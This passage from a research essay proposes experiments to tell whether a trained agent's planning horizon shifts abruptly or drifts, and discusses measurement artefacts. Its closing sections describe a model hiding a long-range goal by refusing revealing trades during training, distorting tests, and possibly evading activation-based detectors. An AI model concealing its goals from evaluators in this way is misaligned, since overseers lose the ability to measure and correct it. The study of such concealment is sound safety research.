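| An animal's abrupt learning curve | Behaviour, perhaps as an association crosses a threshold | Parameter updates that cross a threshold |

The comparison between people and language models is loose, because a person's brain changes physically whenever they learn something or reach a conclusion they remember. Someone who becomes a longtermist on Monday is still one on Tuesday. But a language model can reason without its weights changing, so a conclusion it reaches during a task may disappear when the task ends.

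Some experiences seem to change a preference abruptly. In 1955, John Garcia and colleagues gave rats sweetened water while exposing them to radiation, which makes rats ill, and the rats afterwards avoided the sweet taste. A person who falls sick after eating a bad oyster may refuse oysters for years. Such taste aversions are the closest natural equivalent to one very large parameter update. But they attach a strong reaction to one taste, which is a much simpler change than extending concern from one's own family to people 10,000 years in the future.

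Scher's converts are therefore much better evidence that a system's time horizon can change suddenly through reasoning or new information than through a few steps of gradient descent. They do not answer DavidW's argument about the local slope, because when a system lengthens its horizon by reaching a conclusion, no update has to favour a longer horizon. His argument does not rule out this kind of conversion either. He asked why gradient descent would give a model an incentive to be capable of radical shifts in its values, but gradient descent may not need to provide that incentive. Training rewards models for following arguments to their conclusions because that helps with mathematics, programming and advice, and a model with that ability might also apply it to its own goals.

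## Tests that could tell a jump from a drift

Measuring the same agents' indifference points repeatedly during training could settle much of the dispute between Scher and DavidW. Researchers have already used most of the necessary methods separately. But factors unrelated to an agent's objective can make a gradual change look sudden or a sudden change look gradual.

### A study that would answer the question

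The test must let the agent give up reward in the current episode for reward after the episode ends. A very simple example is the take-or-give game. In the version that Krueger and colleagues ran, cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step, while training counts only the current step's reward. An agent with a discount factor of γ per step should cooperate only if γ is above 0.5. Researchers could measure γ by varying the later reward to find where the agent is indifferent. An agent that is indifferent at a later reward of 0.625 has a γ of 0.5/0.625, or 0.8, and one that is indifferent at 5 has a γ of 0.1.

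The study needs a larger network than theirs, such as one that controls the coin agent. Suppose the agent can plant a coin, which later grows into several. During training, every planted coin ripens before the ten-minute bell, so the agent learns what planting does. In the tests, some coins ripen after the bell, in a world the agent knows will not reset. The researchers switch off parameter updates during the tests, because updates might change the objective they want to measure.

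At each checkpoint, the researchers vary the delay and the number of coins, and record the probability that the agent plants. Fitting a logistic curve to these probabilities gives the indifference point and, separately, how randomly the agent chooses. The offers need to cover a wide range. If the largest is 100 coins for one, an agent whose γ for that delay rises from 0.001 to 0.009 will still usually refuse every offer, and its horizon will seem to start growing only when γ approaches 0.01.

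One group of agents should train in worlds that often force a choice between coins now and coins after the bell, and another in worlds that rarely do. Wheaton's argument predicts that the first group's horizons will stay short, but gives much less basis for predicting the second group's. Some agents should also rotate among copies of the world during training, so that they never harvest what they planted. If planting past the bell appears only in agents that stay in one world, an accidental training incentive is a likely explanation.

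The study also needs many runs with different random starting parameters, called seeds. If a jump occurs in one run in twenty, the chance of seeing no jumps is 60 per cent with ten runs and less than 1 per cent with a hundred. To check the analysis, the researchers could run the same tests on simple planning programs. They would raise the programs' γ slowly in one series and abruptly in another. If the analysis can't tell the two series apart, it won't work on trained networks either.

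With a language model, the trade could be between using computing time on the present task and saving it for a later one. Training a large model a hundred times would cost too much, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a cheaper substitute. They took a finished model, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and continued training, repeating this 80 times for each mixture of training data. The copies share most of their parameters, however, so if the earlier layers already contain a long horizon, every copy may inherit it.

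### How a gradual change can look like a jump

The method of scoring can make steady progress look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this to explain many of the sudden gains that others had reported in larger models. If a task needs L correct steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p independently of the rest, its chance of success is p^L. For a task of 20 steps, this gives:

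| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Suppose planting a coin takes 20 correct moves. An agent that had always wanted later coins would rarely plant one until its accuracy was high. Someone who counted only planted coins might think it had suddenly started to care about the future. Scoring each move separately would show a gradual gain in skill.

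Small tests can also make a drift look like a jump, because they can miss a weak ability. A model with a success rate of 1 per cent will more often than not fail all 50 attempts on a 50-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, they found that every model they tested in the GPT-3 family did better than chance at arithmetic, including the smaller ones that had seemed unable to do it.

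Pass/fail judging can also make a steady drift look like a jump. Suppose a judge scores an agent's written plans from 0 to 100 for concern about the future, and counts a plan as long-term if it scores above 50. The average score rises steadily from 20 to 80 over training, and individual plans vary around it with a standard deviation of 3 points. The share of long-term plans then rises from 5 to 95 per cent while the average moves from 45 to 55, which takes only a sixth of training. Rao and colleagues point out that alignment has no smooth, calibrated measure that could replace pass/fail judgements. Researchers studying time horizons can avoid a cut-off by measuring an indifference point, which can vary continuously.

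Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a drift look like a jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of small language models with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 steps for most of a 143,000-step training run. A change that took 10 steps and one that took 900 could both fall between two of these checkpoints. A change that took 5 per cent of training would span about seven checkpoints, but one that took 1 per cent would span only one or two. Once researchers know roughly when a change happened, they can retrain from the checkpoint before it on the same data in the same order, saving every ten steps.

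Baherwani and colleagues used binary search to find when each ability appeared. They tested the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on, which takes about eight tests instead of 154. This method relies on abilities not disappearing after they appear, which the researchers confirmed for their tasks. The coin study needs the whole series of measurements because a time horizon might lengthen and then shorten again, and because binary search gives a single point in training even for a change that took most of it.

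Some jumps remain even with better scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance at intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams started to improve once the training loss fell below a certain level. This happened whether the researchers measured accuracy, the probability of the right answer or the squared error of the probabilities. But they plotted performance against loss, which often falls slowly late in training, so a sharp bend on the plot could correspond to a long stretch of training.

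### How averaging can hide a jump

By contrast, averaging over runs makes jumps look like a drift, as it did with the pigeons' learning curves. If a hundred agents each switch from a short horizon to a long one within 100 steps, at times spread evenly over 10,000 steps, their average rises in a nearly straight line, although only about one agent is switching at any moment.

Baherwani and colleagues tested language models on simple abilities, such as continuing a repeated sequence, using ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Within a run, the probability of the correct next token typically stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The jump came at very different times for different seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned the task.

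Averaging within a single run can also hide jumps. In another of their experiments, a small network learned 16 separate rules, each of which computed one output from three inputs. The total loss fell in several steps, and each step came from learning one rule. The researchers in the coin study should therefore plot the results for each delay and each kind of reward separately before combining them.

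Lining up the runs at the moment when each one changed most and then averaging them can create a false jump. In a noisy, slowly rising series, the largest single change is partly upward noise, and lining up the runs puts this noise at the same point in each, so it doesn't average out. Researchers can avoid the problem by using half of the test offers to find the moment of change and the other half to draw the curve.

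### Signs of a phase transition

An abrupt shift that reflects a phase transition, a switch between two qualitatively different solutions, should leave several signs besides a steep curve.

| Measurement | If the horizon jumps | If it drifts |
|---|---|---|
| One run, closely spaced checkpoints | Long flat stretches with a short change between them | Change spread over many checkpoints |
| Many runs at one checkpoint mid-training | Two clusters with few runs between them | Many runs at intermediate horizons |
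| Average over runs | Gradual if the runs switch at different times | Gradual |
| Slowly reversing the training pressure | Often changes back at a different pressure | Changes back at about the same pressure |
| Predicting checkpoints left out of the fit | A change-point model does better | A smooth curve does better |

Zhao and colleagues give the best example of clusters. They continued training 80 copies of a small Qwen model on data that included 10 per cent multiple-choice questions. The models in one cluster scored close to zero because they could not use the answer format, while those in the other scored 25 per cent or more. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. They confirmed it with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak.

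In another of their experiments, two grammatical rules fitted the relevant training examples equally well, much as "coins in this episode" and "coins over all time" might earn equal reward. Most six-layer networks followed one rule completely, and some followed the other. Three-layer networks formed a single cluster at about 70 per cent accuracy, so they followed neither rule consistently. Finding only intermediate horizons in small networks would therefore not show that horizons drift in larger ones.

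Clusters at the end of training don't show how fast any run got there, because two groups of agents could have drifted slowly towards different objectives. Clusters partway through training are more informative, because the number of runs between them gives a rough idea of how long each change takes. If switching times are spread evenly over 10,000 steps and 3 runs out of 100 are between clusters at a typical checkpoint, each change takes about 300 steps. If each change took 5,000 steps, about half of the runs would be between clusters at the busiest time. This estimate works only if the researchers measure each agent's indifference point. If they recorded only its most likely choice on a single offer, the agents would form two clusters even under drift, because each choice flips at a threshold.

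Hysteresis means that reversing the training pressure doesn't reverse the change at the same point. Suppose the researchers slowly move the bell from ten minutes to an hour and then back. An agent might start planting coins that take 30 minutes to ripen when the bell reaches 40 minutes, and stop only when the bell is back down to 15. The earlier toy model with a short-term disadvantage behaves this way, since removing a long horizon takes a much larger penalty than preventing one.

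A slow response can look like hysteresis. If an agent's horizon follows the bell with a delay of 500 steps, moving the bell over 5,000 steps shifts the change by 10 per cent of the bell's range in each direction. Moving it over 50,000 steps shrinks the shift to 1 per cent, whereas true hysteresis would remain much larger. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which would slow the return, so it should stay constant in this test. Networks can also lose some of their ability to learn when they train on one task after another, according to work that Rao and colleagues cite. In their own alternating training, the resistance they first observed turned out to come from a difference in answer length.

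Even real hysteresis shows only that the agent's present state depends on its history, not that the change was quick or that the objective changed. The absence of hysteresis doesn't rule out a jump. The idealised learner that Elliott and colleagues used to predict the stages of the cheese-seeking mouse can shift its weight directly from one solution to another, so it doesn't get stuck in the old one.

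A change-point model assumes that the horizon has one value before some step τ and another value after it. To test it, the researchers fit it and a smooth curve to every second checkpoint, then see which predicts the remaining checkpoints better. A straight line would be too easy to beat. A fairer rival is the logistic curve

h(t) = h₁ + (h₂ − h₁) / (1 + e^(−(t−τ)/w))

where h₁ and h₂ are the old and new values and w sets the width of the change. When w is close to zero, this curve is the change-point model. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 4.4w steps, so in a run of 100,000 steps, a change within 1 per cent of training means a w below about 230. An estimate of w and its uncertainty says more than a verdict for one model or the other, and lets readers apply their own cut-off.

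Even if the change-point model fits best, this may be weak evidence of a jump when no checkpoint falls within the change, because every small transition width w then fits equally well. Neighbouring checkpoints also tend to resemble each other, so a horizon that wanders at random can appear to have a change point. Researchers can guard against this by testing whether the fitted w predicts new runs. They should also repeat the fit for both the discount factor γ and the horizon 1/(1−γ), since a change can be gradual on one scale and steep on the other.

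### A changed objective, better planning or a new belief

All these signs could accurately identify a jump in planting even if the agent's objective stayed the same. To test whether the objective changed, the researchers can take the checkpoints from just before and just after the jump, hold their parameters fixed, and vary what they tell each one about the future it can affect. In one condition, they tell the agent that the world will reset at the bell. In the other, they tell it that the world will continue and that it will be able to collect what it planted.

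If the earlier checkpoint starts planting as soon as it learns that the world continues, its objective already extended past the bell, and the jump during training was probably a change in belief. If the earlier checkpoint plants in neither condition, but the later one plants only when the world continues, a change in belief alone can't explain the difference. An agent that plants even when it knows the world will reset may just have a habit of planting.

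The agent might also start making the trade because it has become better at planning. To check this, the researchers can offer the same trade with the same number of moves and the same delay, but have the coins ripen before the bell. If the agent starts making both trades at the same checkpoint, it has probably become better at planting. The researchers can also remove the need for planning by replacing the 20 moves with a single button. A jump is good evidence of a change in the objective if it occurs only for coins that ripen after the bell and still occurs when the agent just has to press a button.

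The test may fail if the agent doesn't believe what the researchers tell it. A language model may treat "your savings will carry over to the next task" as part of a story. The researchers should first check that the information changes the model's predictions, for example by asking it how much computing time the next task will have. Even then, a model can repeat a claim correctly without acting on it.

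Internal measurements could then show whether the model's representation of time horizons changed along with its choices. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that activations representing deadlines from seconds to centuries form an orderly arrangement. Activations for prompts without a deadline are outside this arrangement at first but join it by the start of the model's reply. Their position in it might therefore indicate the model's default horizon. If this position moved from hours to years between two checkpoints, just when the indifference points changed, a change in skill would be a less plausible explanation for the new choices.

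The researchers could also copy internal states from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. Baherwani and colleagues did this with attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. They copied the patterns of 16 attention components into the checkpoint from before an ability appeared, and this produced most of the missing performance. If the same procedure made the earlier coin agent plant past the bell, the researchers would have found an internal change that is enough to produce the new behaviour. The copied patterns might still carry a skill or a belief, so the researchers would again need the coins that ripen before the bell as a comparison.

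### A model that declines the revealing trade

Concealment is the hardest problem, because a model that knows it is in training can hide a long-range goal by refusing the trade that would reveal it. Carlsmith explains that this is worthwhile only if the model expects that earning high reward in training will keep its goal largely intact, and that later systems with this goal will gain enough power to justify the wait.

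A model that hides its interest in the planted coins refuses them, just as a model with no interest would. If both always refuse, their refusals can't be used to tell them apart. Making more offers helps only if the model hiding its interest sometimes slips and accepts one. If it slipped independently on 2 per cent of offers, the chance of at least one slip in 200 offers would be about 98 per cent, but a model that followed a consistent rule might never slip.

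Concealment also distorts the other tests. Suppose an agent's horizon lengthens gradually before it understands its training. Planting past the bell would slowly become more common, then stop suddenly when the agent realised what the tests were for. An observer might conclude that training had abruptly shortened its horizon. In a hysteresis test, the agent would comply as soon as the pressure reversed, so a lasting change would look easy to undo.

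The horizon might even keep changing without any visible effect. Carlsmith describes Katja Grace's point that once a model plays along with training for the sake of a distant goal, the content of that goal no longer affects its reward, so training may change the goal freely as long as the model still has a reason to play along. In the earlier calculation with a g of 1, any horizon beyond about 14,000 episodes was long enough to provide that reason. An agent past that point could drift to 20,000 episodes or jump to a million with no change in its behaviour or score.

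Carlsmith is not convinced that playing along with training would protect a model's goal. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years, while a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at it, in return for billions of dollars to spend on good causes. The altruist might come to love bricks and lose interest in the causes. A model that expected training to change it this much would have less reason to hide its goal, although it might still play along if it thought refusing would change it more.

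Researchers can avoid most of this problem by starting with agents too simple to understand that they are in training. Such a study could show whether gradient descent can suddenly lengthen an objective's horizon, but not whether this happens in a language model that has read about its own training.

### Looking inside the model

Internal measurements are the main remedy for concealment, since a model that controls its answers may not control its activations. But a detector for long horizons has to learn from labelled examples, and the labels usually come from the model's behaviour. If the model is already hiding its goal, the labels will be wrong. Researchers could train the detector on checkpoints from before the model understood its situation. But the way the model represents time may have changed since then, and the detector could suddenly stop working even though the horizon had stayed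 the same.

Internal signals and behaviour can also fail to match without any deception. The sharp turn that Rao and colleagues saw in their model's parameters did not match the rise in harmful answers. In the Qwen model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied, simple detectors identified the time preference best at layer 26, with 99.2 per cent accuracy, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22 and only weakly at layer 26. The layer where a preference is easiest to detect therefore may not be the one where it most influences choices. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the model has a rich representation of time that only weakly influences its behaviour.

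A detector that reports a sudden change is not enough. The researchers also need to alter the internal quantity and check whether the agent's choices change, including in trades where it has no reason to suspect a test.

Researchers could test the method blind. One team would train some models to have long horizons and hide them, and train others to have short horizons. A second team would then try to sort the models using only internal measurements. Success would show that the method works on horizons that were trained in deliberately. A horizon that arose by accident might take a different internal form, and the detectors could miss it.
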